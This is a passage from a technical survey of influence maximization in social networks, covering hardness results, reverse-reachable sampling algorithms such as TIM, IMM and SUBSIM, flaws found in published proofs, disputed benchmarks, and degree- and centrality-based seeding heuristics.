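They also construct a network in which greedy does very badly. It has two stars, each with a centre and 10,000 outer nodes, and a separate group of 100 nodes all linked to one another. A node becomes active with probability 1/10,000 if it has one active neighbour, and with certainty if it has two. The centre of a star has a spread of 2, slightly more than any node in the group, so greedy with two seeds picks the two centres and activates four nodes on average. Two seeds in the group would activate all 100 of its nodes.

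Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, prove that clustering seeds is optimal for a broad class of random networks. A node activates once it has r active neighbours, with r at least 2, and the network consists of communities nested inside larger ones, with denser links at the lower levels. The planner knows this structure but not the individual links, and so decides only how many seeds each community gets. In very large networks, the best choice is to put them all in the densest community, provided even the least likely links have a probability well above 1/n^(1+1/r), where n is the number of nodes. This condition is weak, since for r = 2 and a million people this bound is one in a billion, or about one link to the rest of the network per thousand people.

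The proof relies on how such a cascade behaves inside one community. At the critical density, a few seeds activate either a handful of nodes or the whole community. If the seeds placed so far have not activated the community, the next seed has a better chance than the previous one had. Splitting the seeds between communities loses this advantage. Once one community is fully active, enough nodes outside it have r active neighbours to carry the cascade further.

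### The set-cover reduction

With fixed thresholds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a 1/n^(1−ε) fraction of the best spread unless P = NP. Kempe and colleagues prove this by reduction from set cover, the problem of deciding whether k subsets from a given collection together contain all m items. They build a network with one node for each subset, one for each item, and mᶜ extra nodes, where c is a large constant. An item's node activates once the node for any subset containing it is active. Each extra node activates only when all m item nodes are active.

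If some k subsets cover all the items, seeding them activates every item and hence every extra node. If no k subsets do, at least one item stays inactive, so the only active extra nodes are those the planner seeded, and fewer than m + k nodes are active in total. With 100 items, c = 3 and a budget of 20 seeds, the best spread is either more than a million or less than 120. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 8,000 of the optimum could distinguish these cases and so solve set cover. Raising c brings this factor as close as desired to the size of the whole network. Since any k seeds activate at least k of the n nodes, an algorithm can guarantee hardly more than an arbitrary choice of seeds does.

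The maximum coverage construction behind the 63% limit for IC uses almost the same network, but every covered item counts towards the total there, whereas covering 99 of the 100 items here is worth almost nothing. Making the thresholds random does not help by itself. If a node's activation function is 0 until all its in-neighbours are active and 1 from then on, the node behaves the same way whatever threshold it draws.

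The construction needs one-way edges, but fixed thresholds can reproduce their effect in an undirected network. To let u activate v but not the reverse, place a ring of four nodes p, q, r and s between them, with u linked to p and v linked to r, the node opposite p. Node r needs two active neighbours to activate, and the other three ring nodes need one. If u is active, it activates p, then p activates q and s, which together activate r, and r passes the activation on to v. If only v is active, r has one active neighbour and the cascade stops there. In *On Approximating Target Set Selection*, Charikar, Naamad and Wirth (2016) prove that the n^(1−ε) hardness also holds on undirected networks.

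### The smallest seed set that activates everyone

Target set selection is the reverse problem of finding the smallest seed set that activates the whole network when every node has a fixed threshold. Ning Chen, who introduced the problem, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a seed set within a factor of 2^(log^(1−ε) n) of the smallest size. This factor grows faster than any power of log n but slower than any positive power of n. The result holds even if every threshold is at most two and the number of neighbours per node is bounded. It also holds if every node needs half of its neighbours to be active.

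Chen assumed that NP problems have no algorithms running in only slightly more than polynomial time. In *Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations*, Feige and Kogan (2019) assume only that P ≠ NP, and their hard networks have exactly three neighbours per node and thresholds of one or two. The mixture of thresholds makes these networks hard. If all the thresholds are one, a single seed in each connected component is enough, and if all are two, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the optimum.

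How well the problem can be approximated also depends on the number of links. If every threshold is two and nodes have four neighbours on average and at most five, approximating the optimum within any constant factor is NP-hard. A constant factor is achievable if the average is below four by any fixed amount.

Charikar and colleagues obtain a much larger factor, n^(1/2−ε), from the conjecture that no fast algorithm can detect a small dense cluster hidden in a random network. For a million nodes, that is close to 1,000. The best known algorithm guarantees only a factor of about n/log n.

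Finding a small target set is probably hard even when the smallest one is tiny. In *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations*, Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues (2014) consider algorithms whose running time is any function of k, the size of the smallest target set, multiplied by a polynomial in n. The algorithms may return any target set whose size is bounded by some function of k. The researchers show that no such algorithm exists unless two complexity classes, FPT and W[P], are equal, which most researchers doubt. If the classes differ, an algorithm with this running time cannot guarantee a target set of at most 1,000 nodes for networks of every size, even when ten seeds are enough.

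The proof treats the network as a logic circuit. A node with threshold one works as an OR gate, and a node that needs all its in-neighbours works as an AND gate. Finding a small target set then means finding the fewest inputs that make the circuit's output true. Seeds placed inside the circuit could bypass its logic, so Bazgan and colleagues use many copies of the circuit that share the same inputs. Any small seed set then leaves at least one copy with no seeds inside it.

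The problem is easy on trees. An algorithm can work from the leaves to the root, counting for each node the children that become active without its help. If this number reaches the node's threshold, the node needs no further help. If it is one short, the node can be left for its parent to activate. A node that is further short, or a root that is short at all, becomes a seed. The same piece-by-piece approach extends to networks of low treewidth, where it takes polynomial time if the treewidth and the maximum number of neighbours are both fixed.

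There is also a general upper bound on the size of the smallest target set. Put the nodes in random order and seed each node that has fewer earlier neighbours than its threshold. All the others then activate in order. If v has d(v) neighbours and threshold t(v), with t(v) no larger than d(v), it is equally likely to come in any position among itself and its neighbours, so it becomes a seed with probability t(v)/(d(v) + 1). Some order must do at least as well as the average, so there is always a target set of size at most

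Σ t(v)/(d(v) + 1), with the sum taken over all nodes v.

In a network of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each and thresholds of six, this gives an upper bound of 545 seeds. The bound can be far from tight. Suppose every edge in the running example works for certain, *d* needs both *b* and *c*, and every other node with in-neighbours needs only one. If we count only in-neighbours, and count *a* and *f* as certain seeds because they have none, the bound is four seeds, but *a* and *f* are enough.

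### Nearly diminishing returns, and communities arranged as a tree

The hard networks so far contain nodes that stay inactive until several neighbours are active. *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2017) studies a much milder departure from diminishing returns, partly because data on real cascades suggest that a second exposure often has more effect than the first. Let f(i) be the probability that a node is active when i of its neighbours are. The paper calls f "2-quasi-submodular" if f(2) is more than twice f(1) and each neighbour after the second adds no more than the one before it.

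A small change is enough to break diminishing returns. Under IC with a probability of 10% per edge, the first three active neighbours add 10, 9 and 8.1 percentage points to a node's chance of activation. If the chance with one active neighbour drops to 9%, and the chances with two and three stay the same, they add 9, 10 and 8.1 points.

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that for every such f there is a constant τ > 0 for which it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^τ of the best spread, even if every node follows the same f. Their proof uses the small extra effect of the second neighbour to build an AND gate, a group of nodes whose output activates with a fixed probability if all the inputs are sufficiently active, and almost never if one input falls far short. A large AND gate can then check whether the seeds cover every item, as in the set-cover reduction.

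In theory, therefore, the best possible guarantee drops from 63% to below any constant as soon as the second neighbour counts for slightly more than the first. The loss may be small on networks of realistic size, because τ is below 1/12 in the main part of the proof (directed networks with f(1) > 0), and a million to the power 1/12 is only about 3.2.

Schoenebeck and Tao also ask whether realistic community structure makes the problem easier. In their model, communities divide into smaller ones like the branches of a tree, and the strength of the tie between two nodes depends only on the smallest community that contains both. With fixed thresholds, the n^(1−ε) hardness remains. In their hard networks, nodes in one community must activate nodes in another, which then help to activate more nodes in the first. If influence between any two branches runs only one way, an algorithm finds the optimum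 in time proportional to n³k².

This is compatible with the theorem that all seeds belong in the densest community, which assumes that every node has the same threshold and that each community is a fixed share of a very large network. The hard networks contain communities of a single node, and Schoenebeck and Tao set the tie strengths so precisely that a crucial node receives either exactly the influence it needs or slightly less.

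### Methods that work without submodularity

Angell and Schoenebeck turned the community idea into a practical heuristic. It repeatedly splits the network in two until only single nodes remain, then works back up. For each part and each number of seeds i up to k, it tries every way of combining the best j seeds found in one half with the best i − j found in the other, and keeps the combination with the largest spread. It can therefore choose ten seeds in one cluster that are valuable together, even if the first adds almost nothing by itself.

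They compared it with the greedy algorithm on two artificial networks and two real ones, using 20 seeds. Besides IC and LT, they tested the deflated model and an "S-cascade", in which a node has a 50% chance of activating when two thirds of its neighbours are active but only a 0.3% chance when a tenth are.

| Network | Nodes | IC, greedy | IC, communities | S-cascade, greedy | S-cascade, communities |
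|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 1 | 1,024 | 65 | 70 | 96 | 102 |
| Artificial 2 | 2,048 | 71 | 80 | 82 | 103 |
| Co-authorship | 5,276 | 30 | 31 | 51 | 79 |
| Facebook | 1,034 | 125 | 131 | 24 | 88 |

Across the four networks, the method's average gain over greedy was 8% for IC, 6% for LT, 22% for the deflated model and 88% for the S-cascade. Each estimate of spread averaged only 100 simulations, so noise may explain part of the smaller gains. The method did better when its splits matched the real communities more closely. It has no general guarantee. In one case it took four days on the co-authorship network, about nine times as long as greedy.

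Sandwich approximation does give a guarantee, although its strength depends on the network. *From Competition to Complementarity* (2015) introduced it for products that complement each other, where owning one makes a person more likely to adopt the other. The method requires two submodular functions, one that is never above the true spread σ and one, ν, that is never below it. Run greedy three times, on the lower bound, on ν and on σ itself, and keep whichever of the three seed sets has the largest true spread. If greedy on ν returns the set T, then

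σ(T) ≥ [σ(T)/ν(T)] · (1 − 1/e) · σ(S*),

where S* is the best seed set. This follows because ν(T) is at least 1 − 1/e of the largest value of ν, which is at least σ(S*). If the upper bound overstates the spread of T by a quarter, the guarantee is 0.8 × 63%, or about 51%. The lower bound gives a similar guarantee, but one that depends on the unknown set S*.

The method solves the example with 1,000 copies of *d*. In the upper bound, *b* and *c* each activate every copy with probability 1/2, and together they activate every copy with certainty, as under LT. The bound for *b* alone is about 502, so greedy picks *b* and then adds *c*. For that pair the upper bound equals the true spread, so the full guarantee for two seeds applies.

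But suppose each copy needed 100 particular nodes and the budget allowed only 50 seeds. A similar upper bound would count half the copies as active when none would be, and the guarantee would be almost worthless. Ma (2020) points out in *Influence Maximization Under Generic Threshold-based Non-submodular Model* that a poor choice of bounds can lead to seeds that are arbitrarily far from optimal.

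Ma works directly with fixed thresholds instead, deleting nodes one at a time under conditions designed to leave the best seed set unchanged or nearly so. On Facebook and Twitter data, this was orders of magnitude faster than the methods Ma compared it with. A small example shows why adding seeds one by one is unreliable. In a network of 19 nodes with thresholds of two, Ma's set of five seeds activates every node but shares only one node with the best set of three.

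### What this means for a defender

These hardness results do not guarantee a defender protection, because they rule out only a fast algorithm that succeeds on every network, and an attacker needs to succeed on just one. Schoenebeck and Tao prove a version for networks with random links, but they choose the thresholds and community structure to make the problem hard. An attacker may also be satisfied with far less than the optimum, or need very few seeds. A network of 1,000 nodes has about 166 million possible sets of three seeds, and with fixed thresholds and no other randomness, a single simulation of each set shows exactly how far its influence spreads.

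The hardness is more of a problem for a defender who wants to be sure that no small seed set can do great damage, because failing to find such a set is weak evidence that none exists. In the example with 1,000 copies of *d*, a defender who simulated an attack with the greedy algorithm would find fewer than three active nodes, although two well-chosen seeds activate 1,003.

A defender can sometimes limit how many nodes become active without searching, by extending an inequality that Feige and Kogan use for target sets. Suppose that no node has more than ten neighbours and that each needs six active ones. Every node that activates, other than the seeds, has at least six links to nodes that were already active, and no link is counted twice. If s seeds lead to x active nodes, there are at most 5x links among those nodes, so 6(x − s) ≤ 5x and hence x ≤ 6s. Whichever 20 seeds an attacker chooses,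 at most 120 nodes become active. If each node needed only five active neighbours, the same calculation would give no limit.

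## Algorithms that choose seeds in very large networks

Choosing 30 seeds from the 10,748 physicists with the plain greedy algorithm takes about 322,000 evaluations of σ. At 10,000 simulations per evaluation, the number Kempe and colleagues suggested, that is 3.2 billion simulated cascades. Choosing k seeds in a network of n nodes and m edges takes time proportional to k·n·m·r, where r is the number of simulations per evaluation. Tang, Xiao and Shi (2014) note in *Influence Maximization* that the algorithm can take days even when n and m are only a few thousand.

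Using fewer simulations makes the estimates too rough for the greedy algorithm, which often has to choose between candidates whose gains are almost equal. *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (Požar and Krész, 2026) calculates that 10,000 simulations estimate a node's activation probability with a standard error of at most 0.005. With 100 simulations, the error could be ten times as large.

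### Skipping candidates that cannot win

The lazy greedy algorithm CELF avoids many evaluations after the first seed. Because spread is submodular, a node's gain from an earlier round is an upper bound on its current gain. CELF sorts the candidates by their latest known gains, re-evaluates the one at the top and moves it to its new place in the list. When the node at the top has an up-to-date gain, CELF selects it, because no other node can have a larger gain.

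In the running example under IC, the list after choosing *a* is *b* and *c* with old gains of 1.75, *d* and *f* with 1.5, and *e* with 1. Re-evaluating the first four puts *f* on top with a gain of 1.390625, which is more than the old gain of *e*, so CELF picks *f* without evaluating *e* again. A large network typically has many nodes like *e*, whose old gains are too small for them to need re-evaluation.

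CELF picks the same seeds as plain greedy if σ is exact. If each evaluation uses new simulations, noise can make a node's marginal gain appear to rise as seeds are added. Under IC and LT, drawing a sample of live-edge graphs once and reusing it for every evaluation avoids this, because the average number of nodes reachable from the seeds in a fixed collection of graphs is submodular.

Leskovec and colleagues introduced CELF in 2007 for outbreak detection, where it ran up to 700 times faster than the plain greedy algorithm. But CELF still has to evaluate every node once to find the first seed, which takes 107 million simulations in the physicists' network. With 30 seeds, it can therefore reduce evaluations by a factor of at most 30.

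### Working backwards from a random node

In *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012) pick a node at random and find which nodes would have activated it. This avoids running separate simulations for each candidate seed.

To draw one reverse-reachable set under IC, the algorithm picks a target t uniformly at random from the n nodes. It keeps each edge u→t independently with probability pᵤₜ and adds the starting node of every kept edge to the set. It then does the same for the edges into those nodes, and continues until no new nodes appear. The resulting set R contains t and every other node that can reach t in a random live-edge graph.

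Suppose the target in the running example is *e*, and *d*→*e* is live but *f*→*e* is not. The search moves back to *d*, where *b*→*d* is live and *c*→*d* is not, and then to *b*, where *a*→*b* is live. The set is {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*}, and seeding any one of these nodes would have activated *e*. The search never flips a coin for *a*→*c*. Averaged over all targets, it flips only 1.42 coins per set, although the network has six edges.

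These sets are useful because, for every seed set S,

σ(S) = n · Pr[S and R have a node in common].

To prove this, fix a live-edge graph in which S reaches x nodes. S shares a node with R exactly when S reaches the target. The target is equally likely to be any of the n nodes, so S reaches it with probability x/n. Averaging over all live-edge graphs gives a probability of σ(S)/n. Node *a* has a spread of 2.65625, so it belongs to about 44% of reverse-reachable sets.

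A single collection of random sets therefore gives an estimate of the spread of any seeds, which is n times the fraction of sets that the seeds hit. Choosing seeds becomes the maximum coverage problem of hitting as many sets as possible with k nodes. The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the node that belongs to the most remaining sets, then removes those sets. With suitable bookkeeping, making all k choices takes time proportional to n plus the total size of the sets.

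Suppose the first six sets are {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*f*}, {*e*, *f*}, {*b*} and {*a*}. Node *a* is in three of them, and *f* is in two of the remaining three, so the greedy algorithm picks the same pair as before. The estimated spread is 6 × 5/6 = 5, but the true value is about 4.05, so six sets are too few for a good estimate.

### How many sets are enough

The estimates have to be accurate for all possible seed sets at once, or greedy might choose a set that looks good only because of random error. There are roughly nᵏ possible seed sets, and making an error unlikely for all of them multiplies the number of samples needed by about k log n. The number of samples is also proportional to n/σ(S*), because if even the best seeds have a small spread, they hit few of the random sets.

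For 30 seeds in the physicists' network and an error ε of 0.1, a formula by Tang and colleagues gives the number of sets needed as about 1.9 billion divided by σ(S*). With a probability of 1% per edge, each seed activated about three other nodes, so 30 seeds would have a spread of roughly 120, and about 16 million sets would be enough. At 10%, a single seed can activate almost a quarter of the network, so fewer than a million sets would be enough.

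Larger spreads also make each set take longer to draw, but the smaller number of sets offsets this. The search examines an edge u→v exactly when v belongs to R, which has probability σ({v})/n. That is at most σ(S*)/n, so a set takes at most m·σ(S*)/n coin flips on average. Multiplying by the number of sets cancels σ(S*), and the total time is proportional to k(m + n) log n/ε².

Borgs and colleagues prove that this is enough to guarantee 1 − 1/e − ε of the optimum under IC. Their running time has a factor of log n/ε² where plain greedy has n·r. For a million nodes, 10,000 simulations and ε = 0.1, this reduces the factor from 10 billion to about 1,400, ignoring constants. They also prove that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the optimum takes time at least proportional to m + n. The bound they first published lacked a factor of k. Tang and colleagues report that their correspondence with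 Borgs and colleagues revealed a gap in one of the proofs, and the corrected bound includes k.

### From TIM to SUBSIM

The algorithm by Borgs and colleagues stops drawing sets once the searches have taken a certain number of steps, which makes the sets depend on one another. Tang and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin until the first head. Heads outnumber tails half the time, but tails outnumber heads only a quarter of the time. To compensate for the bias, the algorithm has to draw many more sets, which makes it slow in practice.

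Their own algorithm, TIM (Two-phase Influence Maximization), computes how many sets to use before drawing them, which requires a lower bound on σ(S*). The first phase estimates the expected spread of k nodes drawn at random in proportion to their number of incoming edges. This is a lower bound because the best k seeds must spread at least as far. It is often far too low, so an improved version, TIM+, also runs greedy on some of the first-phase sets and uses the spread of the resulting seeds if it gives a higher bound.

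Before TIM, planners with a network of a million nodes had to rely on shortcuts without comparable guarantees, such as picking the nodes with the most neighbours. TIM ran up to 10,000 times faster than earlier algorithms with guarantees. It chose 50 seeds in a network of 41.6 million nodes and 1.4 billion edges in less than an hour on an ordinary machine. This run used ε = 0.2, which lowers the guarantee from 63% to 43% of the optimum.

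IMM, which followed in 2015, finds its lower bound by trying n/2, n/4, n/8 and so on. For each value it draws more sets, runs greedy, and stops if the estimated spread exceeds that value by a sufficient margin. As *A Survey on Influence Maximization in a Social Network* (2018) explains, IMM then reuses these sets to select the final seeds, whereas TIM draws new ones. This made IMM considerably faster in practice, although it has the same time bound as TIM.

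Later algorithms try to stop before generating the number of sets needed in the worst case. SSA ("stop-and-stare") periodically tests its current seeds on new sets and stops when the estimates of their spread from the old and new sets are close enough. OPIM-C splits its sets into two halves and chooses seeds using only the first. The second half gives a lower bound on the seeds' spread that is not biased by the selection. The first half also gives an upper bound on σ(S*), by the same reasoning about remaining gains that showed greedy's pair in the running example to achieve at least 82% of the best possible spread. If the bounds are not close enough, OPIM-C doubles the number of sets and tries again.

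SUBSIM reduces the time needed to generate each reverse-reachable set. Suppose a node has 1,000 incoming edges, each live with probability 1/1,000. On average only one is live, but an ordinary search makes 1,000 random draws, one per edge, to find it. SUBSIM instead draws a random number that determines how many edges to skip before the next live one, so it needs about two draws. A related algorithm, HIST, first fixes a few influential seeds. As Zhang explains, any later search can end as soon as it reaches one of these seeds, because the final seed set is then certain to include a node from that reverse-reachable set.

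### The gap in IMM's proof

Reusing the sets made IMM faster but invalidated its proof. The proof relies on a theorem that greedy succeeds with high probability on any fixed, sufficiently large number of sets. However, the number of sets IMM uses depends on what some of them contain. Chen (2018), in *An Issue in the Martingale Analysis of the Influence Maximization Algorithm IMM*, points out that the theorem doesn't cover this case, because the stopping point may be correlated with whether the sets are misleading. Xiaokui Xiao, who co-developed IMM, acknowledged the problem.

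Chen offers two repairs. The first draws entirely new sets once their number is known, which at most doubles the work. The second keeps the old sets but makes failure so unlikely for each possible number of sets that the total probability of failure stays small, which requires somewhat more sets than the original algorithm.

In tests on co-authorship networks of 15,233 and about 655,000 nodes, with 50 to 500 seeds, the original IMM and both repaired versions achieved practically the same spread. The first repair took up to twice as long as the original, while the second was only slightly slower. Chen left open whether the original algorithm has its stated guarantee despite the error. In 2017, Huang and colleagues identified errors in the first published analysis of SSA as well.

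### Disputed benchmarks

Experimental comparisons have also been controversial. In *Debunking the Myths of Influence Maximization* (2017), Arora, Galhotra and Ranu tested the leading algorithms on a common platform. Their findings contradicted several published results, and they concluded that no single algorithm was best in every respect. In a reply the same year, Lu, Xiao and colleagues, some of whom had developed the algorithms in question, argued that some of the experiments had bugs and that the study had not properly accounted for the trade-off between running time and solution quality.

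The objection about the trade-off matters because the running time depends heavily on ε. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the number of sets that TIM needs by a factor of about 25. It also lowers the guaranteed spread from 53% to 13% of the optimum, although the seeds may be almost as good. A ranking by speed therefore means little unless the algorithms reach similar spreads or offer similar guarantees.

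### Removing the budget from the running time

The time bounds of TIM and IMM grow in proportion to the number of seeds, which is a serious problem if a planner wants thousands. Two papers from 2026 remove this factor. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) first shows that running the algorithm by Borgs and colleagues with fewer steps is not enough.

The counterexample is a network in which every edge has probability 1. Suppose it has 100 million nodes, with one directed ring of a million nodes, 10,000 rings of 1,000 nodes each, and the remaining nodes isolated. The best 10,001 seeds are one in each ring, and they activate 11 million nodes. Whenever the random target lies in the large ring, the search goes all the way around it. If the searches may take only m + n steps in total, those in the large ring use almost all of them. The algorithm then finds only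 about 1,000 of the small rings and activates about two million nodes.

Seddighin solves this by choosing the seeds in phases. After each phase, the algorithm draws new sets and keeps only those that contain no existing seed, so the large ring no longer matters once it contains a seed. A limit on the length of each search stops the algorithm from spending too much time on sets it will reject. The number of phases hardly depends on the size of the network, and the total time is proportional to m + n, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

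Zhang independently found a different algorithm with the help of the AI model GPT-6 Astra. It fills up to εk/3 of the k seed positions with nodes drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to one plus the number of incoming edges. A search stops when it reaches one of these nodes. The searches that would take the most computation pass through many nodes or nodes with many incoming edges, so they are the most likely to stop early. The random seeds may be poor choices, but they make up at most 33 of 1,000 seeds when ε = 0.1, and the approximation guarantee is still 1 − 1/e − ε.

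The new time bound contains 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε². At ε = 0.1 the extra factor is ten, so, ignoring constants, the bound is better than TIM's only if the budget is well above ten seeds. Zhang credits Seddighin with the first algorithm of this kind. Seddighin, who had shared a draft in June 2026, writes that it is unclear whether the model learned the ideas from that work during training or came up with them independently.

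### Models without live edges

Reverse-reachable sets can only be used with models that have a live-edge form, so the guarantees for these fast algorithms do not apply to every model with submodular spread. The time bounds below omit constants, and δ is the probability that the algorithm fails.

| Algorithm | Models covered | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy or CELF | All with submodular spread | k·n·m·r |
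| Original reverse sampling | IC | k(m + n) log n/ε² |
| TIM and repaired IMM | Triggering models, including IC and LT | k(m + n) log n/ε² |
| Sampling in phases (2026) | IC | m + n, with extra factors for log n and ε |
| Random reserved seeds (2026) | IC; other triggering models if sampling their live edges is cheap | (m + n) log(n/δ)/ε³ |

Under LT, the backward search follows a single path. This method fails if the weights into a node add up to more than 1, even when the total is capped at 1 so that spread stays submodular. One can still simulate the process forwards with random thresholds, but the outcome for a single draw need not be submodular, as in the earlier example of node *d* with a threshold of 0.7. The problem therefore does not reduce to maximum coverage.

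*Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (Spaeh, Haris and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the greedy algorithm for these models by adding many seeds at once. The algorithm sets a minimum gain and discards every candidate whose estimated gain is below it. It puts the remaining candidates in random order, tests the first one, the first two, the first three and so on, and adds the largest of these groups whose average gain per node meets the minimum. When no candidates remain, it lowers the minimum slightly and starts again with all nodes.

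This takes on the order of log² n/ε² rounds, however many seeds there are, and each round uses new simulations. For fixed accuracy, the method needs fewer simulations than the best earlier algorithm by a factor of roughly k/log n. Spaeh and colleagues tested it on a Facebook network of 4,039 nodes, where the weights into each node added up to two. For large budgets, it needed a tenth as many simulations as the earlier algorithm and ran 200 times faster, but achieved a slightly smaller spread.

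### Choosing seeds from recorded cascades

Planners who have records of past cascades but no reliable probabilities can treat each record as a graph and look for the seeds that reach the most nodes on average across these graphs. The greedy algorithm can compute these averages exactly, but even its faster variants take time proportional to n times the total number of recorded edges. Among algorithms with a guarantee, the one by Spaeh and colleagues is the first to take time proportional to the number of edges alone, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

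Some algorithms save time by estimating how many nodes each candidate seed can reach. They assign every node a random number between 0 and 1 and store a "sketch" for each candidate, which lists the smallest numbers among the nodes it can reach. If the 100th smallest number is 0.01, the candidate reaches about 10,000 nodes. Cohen and colleagues used sketches for influence maximization in 2014, but they reused the same sketches for all k greedy steps. Spaeh and colleagues argue that the resulting correlations invalidate the earlier analysis. Their algorithm has so few rounds that it can build new sketches for each round.

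The algorithm took a few minutes on 100 cascades in the social network Pokec, which has 1.6 million nodes. The cascades contained 295 million edges in total, too many for lazy greedy. Spaeh and colleagues generated the cascades by keeping edges at random, so this test measures the algorithm's speed but not how well past cascades predict future ones.

The same method works for IC if one draws complete live-edge graphs and treats them as recorded cascades. The standard bound on the number of graphs needed is proportional to n. Spaeh and colleagues prove that n can be replaced with the maximum number of steps in the cascade. For a five-step cascade among a million nodes, the bound becomes 200,000 times smaller. The gain is largest when the step limit is low and most edges are unlikely to be live. Spaeh and colleagues do not expect the method to compete with highly optimized versions of reverse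 sampling in general.

### What total spread leaves out

Reverse sampling is designed to estimate total spread. Požar and Krész point out that two cascades can have the same spread even if one puts many nodes at moderate risk and the other almost certainly activates a few. A defender who must decide which nodes to protect needs each node's probability of activation. Forward simulation provides these probabilities, but it requires the computation that reverse sampling was meant to avoid.

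Approximate formulas require less computation. Požar and Krész compared many of them on real and artificial networks under IC, varying the number of seeds and the edge probabilities. Their own formula, which refines a method that passes activation probabilities from node to node, had the lowest median error on every network.

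## Choosing seeds by degree, by centrality or at random

Greedy selection and its faster versions need the edges and probabilities of the whole network. Many planners instead rank nodes by a simple measure of their position and seed the highest-ranked ones. Others choose seeds at random, which requires no knowledge of the network.

### What each ranking assumes

The degree of a node is its number of neighbours or, in a directed network, its number of outgoing edges. If every edge has the same small probability, the number of nodes a seed directly activates is, on average, proportional to its degree, so ranking by degree works well when most cascades stop after one step. In the running example, *a* ranks first with two outgoing edges, and *b*, *c*, *d* and *f* tie for second. Pairing *a* with one of these four at random gives an average spread of 3.61 under IC, compared with 4.05 for *a* and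 *f*.

Distance centrality ranks nodes by their average number of steps to all other nodes, with the smallest average first. The assumption is that a cascade is more likely to reach nearby nodes, but the measure doesn't count the separate routes to them.

The k-core rank measures how deep a node lies in the densely connected part of a network. The algorithm deletes every node with at most one neighbour, and repeats until no such nodes remain. The deleted nodes have rank 1. It then does the same for nodes with at most two remaining neighbours, which have rank 2, and so on. The reason for seeding high-rank nodes is that a cascade that starts in a dense core has many chances to keep going. In the running example, ignoring edge directions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have rank 2, while *e* and *f* have rank 1. Seeding two of the rank-2 nodes gives a spread of at most 3.5, which is less than the best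 pair achieves, because that pair includes *f*.

Collective influence, introduced in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation* (2015), also takes into account the degrees of nodes further away. For a node v of degree dᵥ and a chosen distance ℓ, the score is

CIₗ(v) = (dᵥ − 1) · Σ (dᵤ − 1), with the sum taken over all nodes u exactly ℓ steps from v.

With ℓ = 1, a node with three neighbours of degree 50 scores 2 × 147 = 294, while a node with 50 neighbours that have no other links scores 0. After each choice, the algorithm removes that node and recalculates the scores. The measure comes from work on breaking a network apart by removing as few nodes as possible. Using it to choose seeds therefore assumes that the nodes holding a network together are also the best places to start a cascade.

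### The experiment on physicists

Kempe and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with choosing seeds by degree, by distance centrality and at random on their co-authorship network of physicists, using up to 30 seeds. Under the linear threshold model, the greedy algorithm's spread was about 18% larger than that of degree and over 40% larger than that of distance centrality, while random seeds did badly. Many of the most central physicists were close to one another, so seeding all of them added little.

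Under IC with a probability of 10% per edge, random selection overtook the degree and distance centrality heuristics once there were more than 12 seeds. The first well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network, probably including most of the other central physicists. With either heuristic, the number of active nodes therefore jumped to about 2,415 and then hardly grew. Random selection eventually hit some influential nodes, and it also chose seeds in places that the main cascade rarely reached. Greedy selection also kept activating more nodes as seeds were added.

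This overlap matters less when cascades are small. Under LT, even 30 greedy seeds activated fewer than 1,200 nodes, so hubs added later still had inactive nodes to reach.

### Discounting the neighbours of seeds

Chen, Wang and Yang (2009), in *Efficient Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, proposed correcting degree for some of this overlap. Suppose a node v has d neighbours, t of which are already seeds, and every edge has probability p. With probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, at least one of those seeds activates v anyway, and seeding v adds nothing. Otherwise it adds v itself and, on average, (d − t)p of its other neighbours. If we ignore everything further away, the expected gain is

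(1 − p)ᵗ · [1 + (d − t)p].

When p is small, this is approximately 1 + p · [d − 2t − (d − t)tp], and the expression in square brackets is the discounted degree. With p = 1%, a node that has 20 neighbours, three of them seeds, has a discounted degree of about 13.5. A simpler version, adaptive degree, counts only the neighbours that are not already seeds.

The discount applies only to a seed's direct neighbours. In the running example, once *a* is a seed, the same calculation with directed edges reduces the estimated gains of *b* and *c* from 1.5 to 0.75. But *d*'s estimate stays at 1.5, the same as *f*'s, because *d* is two steps from *a*. The true gains are about 0.84 for *d* and 1.39 for *f*. In large cascades, such as those in the physicists' network at 10%, most of the overlap is probably between nodes that are not direct neighbours.

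### How close the rankings come to greedy

Erkol, Castellano and Radicchi (2019), in *Systematic comparison between methods for the detection of influential spreaders*, tested 16 heuristics under IC on 100 real networks of 100 to 30,000 nodes. They seeded up to 5% of the nodes and compared each method's spread, averaged over all budgets up to that limit, with greedy's. They set the edge probability to half, one and two times the critical value, around which cascades start to reach a sizeable share of the network.

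At the critical probability, adaptive degree achieved 96% of greedy's spread. At all three probabilities, most heuristics achieved more than 90%, and random seeds more than 60%. The methods hardly differed above the critical probability. Collective influence also did well at and below it, but Erkol and colleagues concluded that adaptive degree was the simplest and most effective of the existing heuristics. Combining three rankings raised the result at the critical probability to 98%.

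Adaptive degree shared only about 55% of its seeds with greedy at the critical probability, so quite different seed sets can achieve almost the same spread. The large budgets may also make the heuristics look better than they would with only a few seeds, because seeds count as active whichever method chose them. In a network of 10,000 nodes, a 5% budget is 500 seeds.

The k-core rank is better at finding one good seed than several. *Efficient collective influence maximization in cascading processes with first-order transitions* (2016) attributes this to severe overlap between the seeds' areas of influence, and reports that an adaptive version does better. *Collective Influence of Multiple Spreaders Evaluated by Tracing Real Information Flow* (2016) also found that k-core seeds cluster together, in a comparison on four networks, including Facebook and Twitter. Even if the best single seed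 is in the core, the best second seed is probably outside it, because the first seed's cascade is likely to reach the rest of the core.

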